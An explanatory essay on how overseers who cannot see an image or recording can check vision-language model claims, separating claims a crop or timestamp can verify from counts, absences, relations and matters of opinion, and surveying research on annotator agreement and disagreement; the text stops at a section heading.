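# Unlocalizable and underdetermined claims about images and sound

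## What can an overseer check without seeing the image?

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use such models to describe photographs, search video and read charts, and the person who receives the answer often can't see the picture. That person is acting as an overseer, which is a person or model that judges another model's claims. An overseer without access to the image or recording must judge the claims from the text and any evidence the model attaches, such as a box around part of the picture.

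Some claims, such as how many apples are in a picture, have a right answer but are hard to check with that kind of evidence. People disagree about others, such as whether a picture is sad, even when they are looking at it. Anyone who trains or supervises these models needs to distinguish the two, because a better check helps only with the first kind.

Take an invented photograph of a street corner on a grey afternoon. A traffic sign stands at the kerb. A crate of apples has tipped over, and the apples lie in the crate, across the pavement and in the lap of a man in a business suit. He sits on a bench at the left edge of the picture, facing the camera. A potted plant stands near the right edge. Three cyclists have stopped to look, and behind them hangs a poster for a beach holiday. A vision-language model describes all this to an overseer who cannot see it, and makes six claims:

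- The sign reads STOP.
- There are 25 apples.
- The plant is to the right of the bench.
- Nobody wears a helmet.
- The scene is melancholy.
- The photographer meant to mock the man on the bench.

### Overseers without access

Blind and low-vision people have to judge a description without seeing the image whenever they use a service such as Be My AI. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) gives examples of errors, such as a model taking a cleaning product for shampoo or reading "6mg" on a label as "8mg". The sentence with the error sounds like the sentences around it. To check a description, users retake the photograph, run it through several apps or ask a sighted person, all of which takes time. Some of the explanations that developers offer don't help either. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) points out that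 a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of an image that influenced a model, is itself a picture.

A reviewer could watch all ten hours of a video, but then the model would have saved no work. Police departments have this problem with body cameras because, according to Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage*, officers collect far more footage than any department can review. The Princeton researchers had 33 students label clips from 185 hours of public footage, noting for instance whether an officer drew a weapon or handcuffed someone, and then tested 12 models on the same clips. On one-minute clips, the best models were right about 77% of the time and the worst 11%. The models included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have long since surpassed, so the figures are a poor guide to current accuracy. Even if a model were right 95%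 of the time, someone would still have to find the other 5%, and the model's text doesn't show which answers are wrong.

The overseer can also be a model. In *Debating for Better Reasoning*, Adhikari and Lapata (2025) had a text-only model judge between vision-language models that argued for different answers. The judge's lack of access to the image stood in for a lack of expertise. Giving a judge the image does not ensure that the judge uses it. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) studies judges that receive the image but rely on the text and favour the answer that sounds more informative. It measures a judge's reliance on the image by how much accuracy the judge loses when researchers withhold it, so a very small loss means that the judge made little use of the image.

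All these cases are problems of scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes two definitions of the term. Amodei and colleagues (2016) described the problem as making effective use of limited human oversight in training AI models, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) described it as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. The reviewer with ten hours of video fits the older definition well. The blind user fits neither exactly, because they lack access to the image, not the skill to count apples. Images are therefore convenient for studying oversight in general, since experimenters can withhold the picture to create this gap in access and reveal it later to find out who was right.

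Often the overseer is one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares this to consultancy, an experimental setup where a single model argues for an answer and a weaker judge questions it. In earlier experiments with human consultants, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. The paper proposes basing acceptance only on checks that the claim has passed, each with a known limit on how often it lets a false claim through, so that the model's persuasiveness has no effect. To use this approach with images, an overseer needs something to run a check on.

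### What a box or a timestamp makes possible

An overseer who cannot see the image can check a grounding output, which is any box, point, crop or timestamp that a model gives as evidence for a claim. Suppose a model claims that a sign reads "STOP" and gives the coordinates of a small rectangle as evidence. The overseer, or a simple program acting for the overseer, cuts that rectangle out of the photograph and sends it to an independent checker, such as a second model or a sighted friend, with the question "What does this sign say?" The checker does not receive the original description or the expected answer. If the checker replies "STOP", the claim has passed a test that did not rely on the first model's description.

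The overseer still has not seen anything, but now has a smaller question to answer: what the letters in a small picture are, rather than whether an account of a street corner is right. A much weaker model can answer it, and a person can do so in a few seconds. A timestamp also narrows the task for a reviewer of body-camera footage, who can watch twenty seconds around the time the model gives for a drawn weapon and skip the rest of the ten hours.

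Cui, Geng and colleagues (2026) used a related check when they built the video benchmark in *Recalling the Past to Answer the Present*. A language model compared each answer with the cited clips and their captions and judged whether the cited events jointly supported it. Human annotators then used the source videos to verify that the answer was correct and the evidence sufficient. The language model saw the proposed answer, so its check was less independent than the one on the STOP crop. Sufficiency is still a demanding standard, because a relevant clip may leave the answer open. The benchmark's 4,983 questions come with 14,968 pieces of evidence, about three each, so even questions with definite answers often need more than one clip.

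If a checker passes one false claim in twenty, adding a second checker with the same error rate and independent errors lowers the rate to one in four hundred. But two models trained on similar data probably share some of their errors, so the real gain will be smaller.

All of this assumes that the model points to the right place. *EG-VQA* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking models to answer questions about videos and cite the time intervals that support each answer, with a short description of what happens in them. A cited interval earns credit only if it overlaps sufficiently with an interval in the reference annotations and its description also matches in meaning. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 45.95% on the more lenient of the benchmark's two accuracy measures, but its evidence score was 10.56 out of 100. People scored 70.95% and 56.34 on the same measures. The strictness of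 the evidence measure must explain part of the model's low score, since even people who answer well do not pick exactly the reference intervals, but it cannot explain the gap between the model and people. With a model like this, an overseer who rejected every claim that its cited clip did not support would reject many correct answers.

Crops also lose their surroundings. A crop containing the letters STOP does not show whether they belong to a traffic sign or to a slogan on the holiday poster. An overseer loses context in a similar way by breaking a description into single claims and checking them one by one. *Atomic Visual Entailment* (Vethiappan, Soydaner and Wijnholds, 2026) split written statements about photographs into their smallest factual parts and had vision-language models judge whether the image supported the statement, contradicted it or left it undecided. Judging each part in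 isolation gave worse results than not splitting the statement at all. Splitting helped only when the model judged the parts together.

The same system draws boxes for its verdicts. If the image supports a statement, the system looks for the thing that supports it, and if the image contradicts the statement, it looks for what the image shows instead. If the image leaves the statement undecided, the system draws no box, because the justification then explains why the image doesn't settle it, and there is nothing to draw a box around.

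### Claims without a region and claims without one answer

A claim is localizable if one region of the image, or one time span of the recording, is enough to establish it, as with "the sign reads STOP". Otherwise it is unlocalizable, whether or not it has a right answer. In the street photograph, the apples lie in three places, and the bench and the plant are at opposite edges, so a crop showing both would be nearly the whole picture. It is hard to say what the model should put a box around for "nobody wears a helmet".

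The other distinction is whether a claim's wording and the input together fix one right answer. A claim is determinate if they do and underdetermined if they do not. The two distinctions sort the six claims as follows.

| Claim | Is one region enough? | Do wording and image fix one answer? |
|---|---|---|
| The sign reads STOP | Yes | Yes |
| There are 25 apples | No | Yes, for the visible apples |
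| The plant is to the right of the bench | No | Yes, if "right" means the viewer's right |
| Nobody wears a helmet | No | Yes, for the people in view |
| The scene is melancholy | No | Apparently not |
| The photographer meant to mock the man | No | No |

Every underdetermined claim is also unlocalizable, since no part of an image can establish what the whole image leaves open. But some unlocalizable claims are determinate, as the apples show, so an overseer who learns that no box can prove a claim still knows very little about whether it is underdetermined. A determinate claim that no region can prove needs better checking, because a right answer exists and the model may have got it wrong without anyone noticing. If the claim is underdetermined, no check can recover an answer that the wording and the image do not contain, so someone has to decide on the training target (the answer, or spread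 of answers, that training rewards a model for giving).

Whether a claim is underdetermined depends on both its wording and the input. There is presumably a fact about whether the photographer meant to mock the man, but the photograph alone does not establish it. The claim may become determinate if the input also includes a letter in which the photographer explains the picture. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Enough*, give the example of asking "What color is the car?" about an image with several cars of different colours. Asking about "the car nearest the sign" would determine the answer. Without that detail, a model should list the cars or ask which one the user means. On a set of photographs with this sort of ambiguity, the five models in the study committed to a single answer between 95.8% and 100% of the time under ordinary prompting. An overseer who has only the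 text could not tell from such an answer that the image contained more than one car.

People readily distinguish between the two kinds of claim when they talk about images. Max Gonzalez Saez-Diez, one of the body-camera researchers, said that a model might report a fight or a gun, but that working out who is to blame is "a human problem, not a technical one". The distinction is sound, although judging blame usually depends partly on determinate facts, such as who reached for a weapon first.

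Checking claims is harder for overseers who can't see the image, as an experiment by Chen and colleagues shows. They asked 15 blind and low-vision participants to identify unreliable claims in descriptions of nine images. They counted a claim as unreliable if it was incorrect, speculative (nothing in the image could verify it) or an opinion. With a single description, participants flagged an average of 0.53 claims per image. Their most common reason was a lack of detail, which is weak evidence of error because a long description can be wrong throughout. When participants instead received a digest of nine descriptions by three models, with the differences marked, the average rose to 2.62, and nearly all their reasons were that the descriptions contradicted one another.

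That is a large improvement for someone who cannot see the image. But of the 118 claims that participants flagged using the digest, only 63 were incorrect. Another 28 were speculative, 13 were matters of opinion, and 13 were false alarms. Contradictions between descriptions exposed both misread images and matters of taste, and participants could not tell which they had found from the contradiction alone.

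### Percent agreement and kappa

Researchers who can show the image to people can ask several of them about it and see whether they agree. An annotator is a person who is asked to label an input they can see or hear. If annotators agree that the sign reads STOP but disagree about whether the image is melancholy, comparing their answers seems to be a way to sort determinate claims from underdetermined ones. This requires a measure of agreement.

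The simplest is percent agreement, the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. Its weakness is that some agreement comes free. Two people who answer yes-or-no questions by tossing coins will agree on about half of them. Kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

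Kappa divides the amount by which the annotators' agreement exceeds chance by the maximum possible excess. It is 1 when they agree on everything, 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Dai and colleagues' benchmark includes photographs of activities in progress. Annotators had to label, among other things, which stage an activity had reached, such as whether a person was still setting up or had begun. The researchers had 120 examples labelled twice, and the labels agreed 86% of the time. With chance agreement at 50%, kappa is (0.86 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.72, which is "substantial" agreement by a widely used rule of thumb. If chance agreement were 80% instead, the same 86% would give a kappa of (0.86 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.30.

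Chance agreement gets as high as 80% when one label dominates. Suppose two annotators label 100 street photographs for whether anybody wears a helmet, and each answers "no" 89 times. Two people answering at random in those proportions would agree on about 80 photographs. Suppose the annotators in fact agree on 86, with both saying "no" to 82 and "yes" to 4, and split on the other 14. Of the 18 photographs in which at least one of them saw a helmet, they agreed on only 4. Kappa is just under 0.3, which is the more informative figure for anyone who cares about helmets. Statisticians call the combination of high raw agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox, and *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* describes it as a problem for all measures of this type.

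Kappa therefore depends heavily on the figure for chance agreement, which nobody observes directly. As *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) stresses, that figure comes from a model of how annotators would have labelled the items without any real agreement. Cohen's version calculates it from how often each annotator used each label. Dai and colleagues set it at 0.50, reasoning that each of their images lies near the boundary between two stages and so offers two options. This assumes that the two labels are equally common, as does an older coefficient, Bennett's S, described in *Counting on Consensus* (2026). The assumption is defensible for the stage labels, but the 86% is an average over several kinds of label, some with more than two options and some, as the researchers acknowledge, with a skewed distribution. The 0.72 is best read as what kappa would be if the design had balanced the labels as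 intended.

Neither measure shows why two annotators differed. In this benchmark, a third reviewer resolved every disagreement. That makes sense when one annotator overlooked a hand already touching a tool, but it is less clearly right when the stage itself is open to interpretation, and Dai and colleagues concede that boundaries between stages are more subjective than object categories. *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?* (Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari, 2019) lists nine reasons annotators' answers differ. Two annotators might agree on 86% of a set of apple counts and on 86% of a set of judgements about melancholy. A slower recount could settle most of the disagreements about apples, but there may be no comparable way to settle those about melancholy.

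## Why can no single region prove a count, a relation or an absence?

A box around one apple in the street photograph proves that the picture contains an apple. Twenty-five boxes prove that it contains at least 25, provided that each box holds an apple and no two hold the same one. They do not prove that there are exactly 25, because another apple might lie under the bench, outside all the boxes. "Exactly" adds a second claim to the first:

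- At least n: there are n different things in the picture, and each is an apple.
- Exactly n: the same, and every apple in the picture is one of those n.

The word "every" covers the whole image, so crops that leave out any part of it cannot establish the second claim. An absence is a count of zero, so there are no examples to list and only the claim about the whole image remains. The model therefore has nothing to put a box around for "nobody wears a helmet".

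Refuting these claims can be much easier than proving them. One crop of a cyclist in a helmet disproves "nobody wears a helmet".

| Claim | What establishes it | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| There is a dog | One region with a dog in it | A search of the whole image |
| There are at least 25 apples | 25 regions, each with a different apple | A search of the whole image |
| There are exactly 25 apples | 25 such regions and a search of everything outside them | One more apple outside the 25 regions, or a full search that finds fewer |
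| Nobody wears a helmet | A search of the whole image | One region with a helmet on someone's head |
| The plant is to the right of the bench | Two regions, their positions and a frame of reference | The same |

The wording of a counting question can limit the area to search. "How many buttons are on the man's jacket?" can be answered from a crop of the whole jacket, because buttons elsewhere don't matter. *ZoomGain* (Shen, He and colleagues, 2026) relies on this when generating questions about small details. Several models answer each question from a crop alone, and the pipeline keeps the question only if their answers are reliable enough. Of the 1,000 questions in the resulting benchmark, 94 are counts. A count is therefore unlocalizable only if the things to be counted could lie outside any one crop.

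Methods that score crops as evidence work best for claims that a crop can settle. *SIEVES* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) trains a small model to judge whether an answer is correct, whether the crops show the relevant part of the image and whether they support the answer. The system withholds answers with low scores. On a benchmark of small details in large photographs, with a 5% limit on errors, it let OpenAI's o3 model answer 23.1% of the questions, compared with 1.7% for the best alternative.

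In training, the crops count as showing the right place if they cover an average of at least 75% of each reference box's area. For the 25 apples, that rule would pass crops that showed 19 in full and missed the other six. An absence has no reference boxes, so the average is undefined. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) uses a stricter judge, which is given only the crops and must reject any answer they don't fully support. That judge ought to reject "exactly 25 apples" even when all 25 crops are perfect and the count is right.

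### Two things and the space between them

To check that the plant is to the right of the bench, an overseer can send two crops to an independent checker, who confirms that one shows a plant and the other a bench. The overseer then compares the crops' coordinates. If the bench's box is centred at 10% of the picture's width and the plant's at 90%, the plant is further right as the viewer sees it. The overseer also has to know that "right" means the viewer's right, not that of the man on the bench, who faces the camera.

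Neither crop is enough on its own. *Evidence-Calibrated Selective Decoding for Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2026), a method that compares a model's answers across crops, always keeps the full image as well, because a crop can cut out one of the two things in a relation. The relation also requires both things to exist. *PVFH-Bench* (2026) tests this by asking, for example, whether an absent object is to the left or right of one in the picture, and it counts any answer that picks a side as wrong.

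"Behind" is harder, because flat boxes do not record depth. In a simple camera, an object's height in the image is

image height = focal length × real height / distance

Doubling both an object's height and its distance leaves its height in the image unchanged, so a one-metre plant five metres away fills the same box as a two-metre plant ten metres away. *BOP-Refer* (Hodan, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 vision-language models the camera's focal length and asked them to draw flat and three-dimensional boxes around objects. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 72.6% for flat boxes and 12.4% for three-dimensional ones, even though the three-dimensional test accepted looser matches. Its three-dimensional boxes were usually centred on the right object in the image, but their distance was often wrong by more than the object's size.

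The researchers expect that knowing the usual sizes of objects could resolve most of this ambiguity. Their test is also stricter than the word "behind", which concerns only the order of two objects. If the bench hides part of the pot, the plant is behind the bench, whatever the distance in metres. But the overseer needs to see where they overlap, and two separate crops may not show it.

### Recordings

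The same logic applies to sound and video, with time in place of space. One timestamp can establish that a speaker says the price, but establishing that the speaker never says it requires the whole recording. Showing that a bell rings three times takes three timestamps and confirmation that it doesn't ring anywhere else. Two timestamps are enough to show that a dog barks before a door slams, without having to decide whose viewpoint to use. Distance is still ambiguous in sound, since a faint voice may be a soft one nearby or a loud one far away.

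Many models process only some of a video's frames, which weakens any claim that something never happens in it. If a model samples one frame per second from ten hours of body-camera footage, it receives 36,000 frames, but an officer's half-second gesture can still fall between two of them. The model could interpret every frame correctly and still be wrong to say that the officer never made the gesture.

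A recording can also leave out what matters. An image can support "nobody wears a helmet" only for people whose heads are in view, so "no helmet is visible" is the more careful claim. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tests whether models make this distinction. It uses pairs of short simulated videos in which objects roll, fall or collide. In one kind of pair, the first video shows the outcome and the second hides it behind a wall. The sixteen models tested acknowledged that they could not tell what happened behind the wall in only 0.3% to 23.7% of cases.

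Telling the models to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient improved the results greatly. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from declining 30% of unanswerable questions to declining 83% across the whole benchmark, which also includes unanswerable questions about clear videos. An overseer therefore shouldn't take an ordinary "it didn't happen" to mean that the model had a clear view.

### Asking for something that is not there

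Some absences can be located in an image. A model can put a box around a bare head, and *Absence is Presence* (2026) notes that workplace safety systems detect workers without helmets as a separate category. In the street photograph, four boxes could show the bare heads of the man and the three cyclists. The overseer would still need to know that there are no other people in the photograph, and that requires a count.

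Models may miss an absence even when its location is obvious. *MissingBench-Verified* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on familiar objects with an expected part removed. The models tended to report the part as present, sometimes even when an external tool's output indicated that it was missing. The test is small and is intended as a diagnostic, not as an estimate of how common the error is.

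Most of the evidence on absent objects comes from referring expression comprehension, a task in which a model draws a box around whatever a phrase describes. In the older datasets for this task, the object is always present. Yang, Ling and colleagues (2026) explain in *Teaching MLLMs to Say No* that training on such data produces false boxes because even a random box sometimes overlaps the target, while "none" is always wrong. *VIRO* (2026) reports that systems that must choose from a list of candidate regions almost never recognise a missing target. In *What Sketches Tell Us about LVLMs* (2026), a model was asked about parts that did not belong to the object in a sketch. It never replied that a part was missing, and it placed an airplane's "bell" at the top of the wing.

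*GroundingME* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 201 descriptions that matched nothing in the picture. With step-by-step reasoning switched off where possible, most models rejected none of the descriptions, and the best rejected 7.0%. These models are now old, and the descriptions were wrong only in small details. One described a boy in long sleeves and black trousers, but the boy in the picture wore short sleeves and blue shorts. A model with reasoning switched on listed the differences and drew a box around him anyway, on the grounds that the description might contain a mistake. That breaks the rules of the test, but a person asked to find the boy might well do the same.

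A more recent comparison shows that training can change this behaviour, but can also make a model worse at queries that do have a target. *VLM-guided Grounding Expert for Generalised Referring Expression Comprehension* (2026) tested the small open model Qwen3.5-9B on photographs of people, and it was right on only 27.2% of queries with no target. Fine-tuning raised this to 89.4% but lowered the score on queries with one target from 90.4% to 73.9%. The paper's own system, which combines the same model with a specialised object detector, scored 86.0% on queries with no target and 84.0% on queries with one, so such a large loss is not inevitable.

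Yang and colleagues found a larger loss with an older model. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples with and without targets raised its correct refusals from 5.3% to 95.4% but cut its correct boxes from 73.6% to 30.1%. Their alternative is a reward that scores a wrong "none" lower than a wrong box. When the object is present, a good box scores 1, a bad box 0 and "none" −1. When it is absent, "none" scores 1 and any box 0.

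Suppose the model puts the chance of absence at q, and its box would be right 70% of the time if the object were there. The average reward is then 0.7(1 − q) for a box and q − (1 − q) for "none", so "none" is better only if q is above about 63%. Training also gives absent cases less weight, which moves the threshold. With this reward and further training, the model refused correctly 61.1% of the time and drew correct boxes 69.6% of the time. Its "none" means that it put the chance of absence above a threshold set by the designers of the reward.

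Even a correct "none" gives an overseer without the image no evidence to check. *PostAlign* (2025), for example, replaces the location with a special rejection marker when the object is absent. The marker is the same whether the model examined the whole image or guessed.

Yang and colleagues try to make refusals more informative by also rewarding an explanation of the mismatch. If the query is "the dog behind the woman" and the dog is in front of her, the model should say so. An overseer can check that explanation with crops of the dog and the woman. If the picture contains no dog, the model has no near miss to point to. It can still describe what is there, as in *Describe, Don't Ask* (2026), where one example is a question about how many computer mice are on a table that has none. Such a description helps only if it covers the whole table.

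### What annotators could outline

The most direct data on whether one region can support an answer come from human annotators. *VQA Therapy* (Chen, Anjum and Gurari, 2023) introduced VQA-AnswerTherapy, a dataset in which annotators outlined the part of an image that each answer rests on. The questions came from two older collections, one of questions blind people had asked about their own photographs and one of questions paid workers had written about pictures from the internet. Ten people had already answered every question. The researchers chose 27,741 questions for which at least two people had given one answer and at least two others had given a different one.

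Two annotators then judged whether each answer was correct. If it was, they said whether it needed no outline, one or more than one, and they drew an outline only if it needed exactly one. The researchers give "How much money is there?", asked about a picture of several coins, as an example that needs more than one.

After the researchers removed answers that failed either test, 12,290 questions remained. The other 56% cannot all be counted as unlocalizable, because removing incorrect answers eliminated most of them. According to the paper's supplement, that step cut the total to 15,430, and the rule about outlines then removed another 3,140. That is about a fifth of the questions that reached the second step, though the share was 7% in the collection of blind people's questions and 32% in the other. Photographs taken by blind people often show a single product held up to the camera, which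 may explain the difference. This fifth includes only questions that people had answered in different ways, and a question dropped out once it had fewer than two usable answers left.

The next step reduced the 12,290 questions to 5,825. The researchers compared the two annotators' outlines for each answer and discarded the answer if the overlap was below 75% of the outlines' combined area. For the discarded answers, both annotators had said that one region was enough, but they had drawn different ones. Sometimes it was unclear how much to include. In other cases, separate parts of the image were each enough to give the answer, so both annotators could have been right.

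In the final dataset, 916 questions (15.7%) had answers that rested on different regions of the picture. For the other 84.3%, people gave different answers about the same region. Questions about text more often led to different regions, for example when one person read the brand on a package and another read the flavour. Questions about colour usually led to one region, since three people might call the same cloth khaki, tan and brown. The share of questions with different regions stays between 13.7% and 16.1% when the researchers vary how closely outlines must match to count as the same. The method may still exaggerate how often answers share a region, because annotators could reuse an outline from an earlier answer, and in 93% of the questions all the final outlines came from one person.

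The researchers also compared their results with the earlier labels for why people's answers differ. When a question was labelled "difficult", all its answers tended to refer to the same region. A typical example is "What kind of bird is this?" Everyone looks at the bird, but people disagree because most of them don't know its species.

### Where the evidence is and whether people agree

Whether one region holds the evidence for a claim is therefore a separate question from whether people agree about the claim. Suppose the model adds that the man on the bench looks amused. A box around his face would contain almost all the evidence in the photograph, apart from what viewers infer from the spilled apples, but some people might see a smile and others a wince.

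| | People agree | People disagree |
|---|---|---|
| One region holds the evidence | The sign reads STOP | The man on the bench looks amused |
| The evidence is spread across the image | Nobody wears a helmet | The scene is melancholy |

The rows show where the evidence is, but not whether it is sufficient. If the man's face is ambiguous, the claim about his expression is still unlocalizable, but the overseer loses little by having only the crop, since people with the full photograph disagree too. In the helmet example, people who can see the full photograph agree easily, but no crop would show the overseer why.

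The right-hand column also contains very different kinds of claims. The bird's species belongs in the same cell as the man's expression because one region holds the evidence for each and people disagree about both, although an ornithologist could name the species. If annotators count the apples in a hurry and get 24, 25 and 27, the count belongs with the melancholy scene, at least until they recount.

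## How is a mistake told apart from a disagreement that lasts?

A disagreement counts as lasting if it remains after the annotators correct their mistakes and someone clarifies the wording and supplies any missing information.

To tell a mistake from a lasting disagreement, researchers can ask people why their answers differ, since agreement scores alone can't distinguish the two. They can also change conditions such as the instructions or the available information and see whether the difference disappears.

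### Nine reasons for different answers

Bhattacharya and colleagues asked workers why people's answers to the same question about an image differed. They used 44,955 questions with differing answers from the two collections behind VQA-AnswerTherapy, 29,921 of them from blind people and 15,034 from paid workers. For each question, five workers looked at the image and the ten answers and ticked all the reasons that applied. The right-hand column below adds what might remove each kind of disagreement.

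| Reason | What it covers | What might remove the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Low-quality image | A blurred, tiny or empty picture | A better photograph |
| Answer not present | A good picture that doesn't show the answer, so people guess | Another photograph |
| Invalid question | No proper question | A proper question |
| Difficult | Questions that need expertise, special skill or a lot of effort, such as counting the sheep in a full field | An expert or a slow recount |
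| Ambiguous | More than one valid reading of the question and image together | Clearer wording |
| Subjective | Opinions, for example about beauty, fashion sense or emotions | Possibly nothing |
| Synonyms | "Round" and "circular" | Merging the answers |
| Level of detail | "Plane" and "Boeing" | Asking for a particular level of detail |
| Spam | A poor answer to a simple question | Discarding the answer |

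The number of sheep is determinate and their beauty apparently isn't, but either question can produce ten answers that differ.

The researchers counted a reason if at least two of the five workers chose it. Ambiguity applied to 81.3% of the questions, different levels of detail to 72.9% and synonyms to 68.3%. Most questions had several reasons, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Spam applied to about 1.1%. "Difficult" applied to about 3% of the blind people's questions and 12% of the others.

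The paper shows the share of subjective questions only in a chart, but we can estimate it from the results for random guessing. A program that guesses at random has an average precision roughly equal to the share of questions with the label. For "subjective", this was 5.1% for blind people's questions and 14.2% for the others, or about 8% overall. The same method overstates the "difficult" shares by about three points, so the true "subjective" shares may also be slightly lower.

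Mistakes could have been common even though the figure for spam was low, because the list of nine reasons has no entry for human mistakes. An earlier list in *Visual Question* (2016) did have one. A worker who saw an honest miscount among the answers would have had to tick "difficult" or another reason.

The label "ambiguous" also covers more than ambiguous wording. In *Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?*, Stengel-Eskin, Guallar-Blasco and colleagues (2022) selected the questions with this label that were most likely to have ambiguous wording. They then asked annotators whether the answers responded to different underlying questions, as when some people name a flower's species and others its colour. The annotators found this in only 307 of 1,249 examples. In many of the examples labelled ambiguous, the question was clear but the image didn't settle the answer, so rewording the question would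 not help.

The labels also record workers' opinions about why other people's answers differed, and the workers often disagreed. Their average kappa scores clustered around 0.5, according to the supplement by Bhattacharya and colleagues. All five workers chose the same reason for only 12,707 questions, or 28%. The nine reasons are a good checklist, but finding out which one applies to a particular claim requires a test.

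### Asking the same person again

One test is to give an annotator the same item again after enough time to forget the first answer. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a 2025 study by Abercrombie and colleagues in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

How often annotators contradict themselves is a baseline for disagreement between people. Suppose every annotator has an 85% chance of saying yes to a question, independently each time. The chance that one annotator gives two different answers when asked twice is 2 × 0.85 × 0.15, or about 25%, and the chance that two annotators differ is the same. If different people disagree no more often than one person does with themselves, they need not hold different views. If they disagree 40% of the time, some of the disagreement must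 come from differences between the people.

A lasting disagreement between people may still come from a mistake. An annotator who never notices the apple behind the leg of the bench will count 24 apples every time. People can also change their answers without having made a mistake.

*Correction as Annotation* (2026) reports how consistently its author marked up the grammar of medieval Latin documents. The same formulas recurred weeks or months apart, and the author annotated them again with no record of the earlier decisions. The two sets of decisions agreed 99.30% of the time on parts of speech and 100% on which word each word depends on. The author treats these figures as an upper bound, since repeated formulas are the easiest place to be consistent, and notes that a second annotator might still have applied the scheme differently.

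In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had an expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label the function of each with one of seven states. Months later, the expert divided the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently in every myth. Much the same functions started one step earlier or later, a pattern that carelessness would be unlikely to produce. The study shows that one person can consistently locate something without consistently labelling it, but with only one reader, it can't show how common the pattern is.

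Researchers can also look for changes over time in a whole group of annotators. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), annotators labelled the sentiment of political text in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. In every batch, they confused "negative" with "neutral" more than any other pair of labels, which the paper attributes to indirect criticism that falls between the two. In batches five to seven, kappa fell because confusion rose across all pairs of labels. The paper attributes that decline to the annotation process, because the language is unlikely to have become more ambiguous in every way at once.

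### Asking annotators to defend their answers

Repeating an answer doesn't explain why the annotator chose it. For *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) collected annotators' reasons for their answers and later had the annotators judge those reasons. The task was natural language inference, in which annotators say whether, given a short text (the premise), a second statement is true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral).

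Four annotators labelled 500 items and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. They could give an item more than one label. At least a month later, they read all 1,933 explanations, including their own, with the names removed, and judged whether each made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the annotators who had given it still judged that their own explanation made sense.

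Annotators stood by 88.6% of their explanations. The 500 items initially had 878 different labels between them, and 129 of these were errors by the researchers' definition. Removing the errors raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can handle several annotators. Agreement reached 0.69 when the researchers kept only explanations that at least two of the other three annotators accepted. Part of that last rise is automatic, since people tend to reject explanations for labels they wouldn't have chosen.

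Even then, items had an average of 1.28 labels each, so some disagreement remained after a check that removed many mistakes. The numbers don't carry over to ordinary data, because the items came from a collection in which earlier annotators had already disagreed.

In one item, the premise said that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the statement was that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction because the text gave a price in cents. That annotator later rejected this explanation, though two of the other three accepted it. Under this strict definition, the label counts as an error because its own author withdrew it. The annotator seems right to have done so, since a lowest price doesn't rule out a higher one. But people can also withdraw a good answer or defend a bad one, especially after reading what others wrote.

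For the street photograph, explanations would at least show what the annotators did. An annotator who gave a count of 24 and explained "I counted the crate and the pavement" would probably withdraw it if reminded of the man's lap. "The sky is grey and he is alone" and "the cyclists are laughing" are both reasonable comments on the mood, and the annotators who wrote them may well stand by them.

### Letting annotators argue

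Annotators can also discuss their answers with one another. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, compared discussion on a subjective task and an objective one. In the subjective task, workers decided whether a product review was sarcastic. In the objective task, they used official definitions to decide whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place.

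Workers first answered alone. The researchers then put them in groups of three with one dissenter, and the groups discussed each case by text in two rounds. Each member then privately chose one of the two labels or "irresolvable". A case counted as resolved only if everyone chose the same label. Some workers dropped out, which left 308 groups, about a third of which had just two people, on opposite sides.

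Workers initially disagreed more about sarcasm, as the researchers expected, but groups discussing sarcasm were no less likely to resolve a case. Their estimated chance was slightly higher, though the difference was not statistically significant. The reasons members gave for disagreeing predicted the outcome better. In the researchers' model, the odds of resolving a case were about a ninth as high when everyone in the group called the case subjective as when nobody did. Vague definitions and contradictory evidence also lowered the odds.

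So it would be a mistake to sort whole tasks into those with right answers and those without. Some disagreements about sarcasm disappeared when a worker reread the review and saw the joke, while some about places remained despite the official definitions. Similarly, annotators might disagree about the mood of a photograph because one of them hasn't noticed the man. However, the workers gave their reasons after the discussion, so some may have called a case subjective because the discussion was making no progress.

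Discussion also made the answers more accurate. The researchers had correct answers for 25 of the sentences about places, and workers did significantly better on these after discussing them. Workers who learned that others disagreed but didn't discuss it showed no significant improvement. When two members of a group disagreed with the third, the group settled on the majority's answer only about half the time, so groups weren't simply following the majority.

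But groups that reached agreement were not always right. Among resolved cases, groups that said the case needed expertise were less likely to have agreed on the correct label. If nobody in a group knows birds, discussion may lead its members to agree on the wrong species.

### More information or more discussion?

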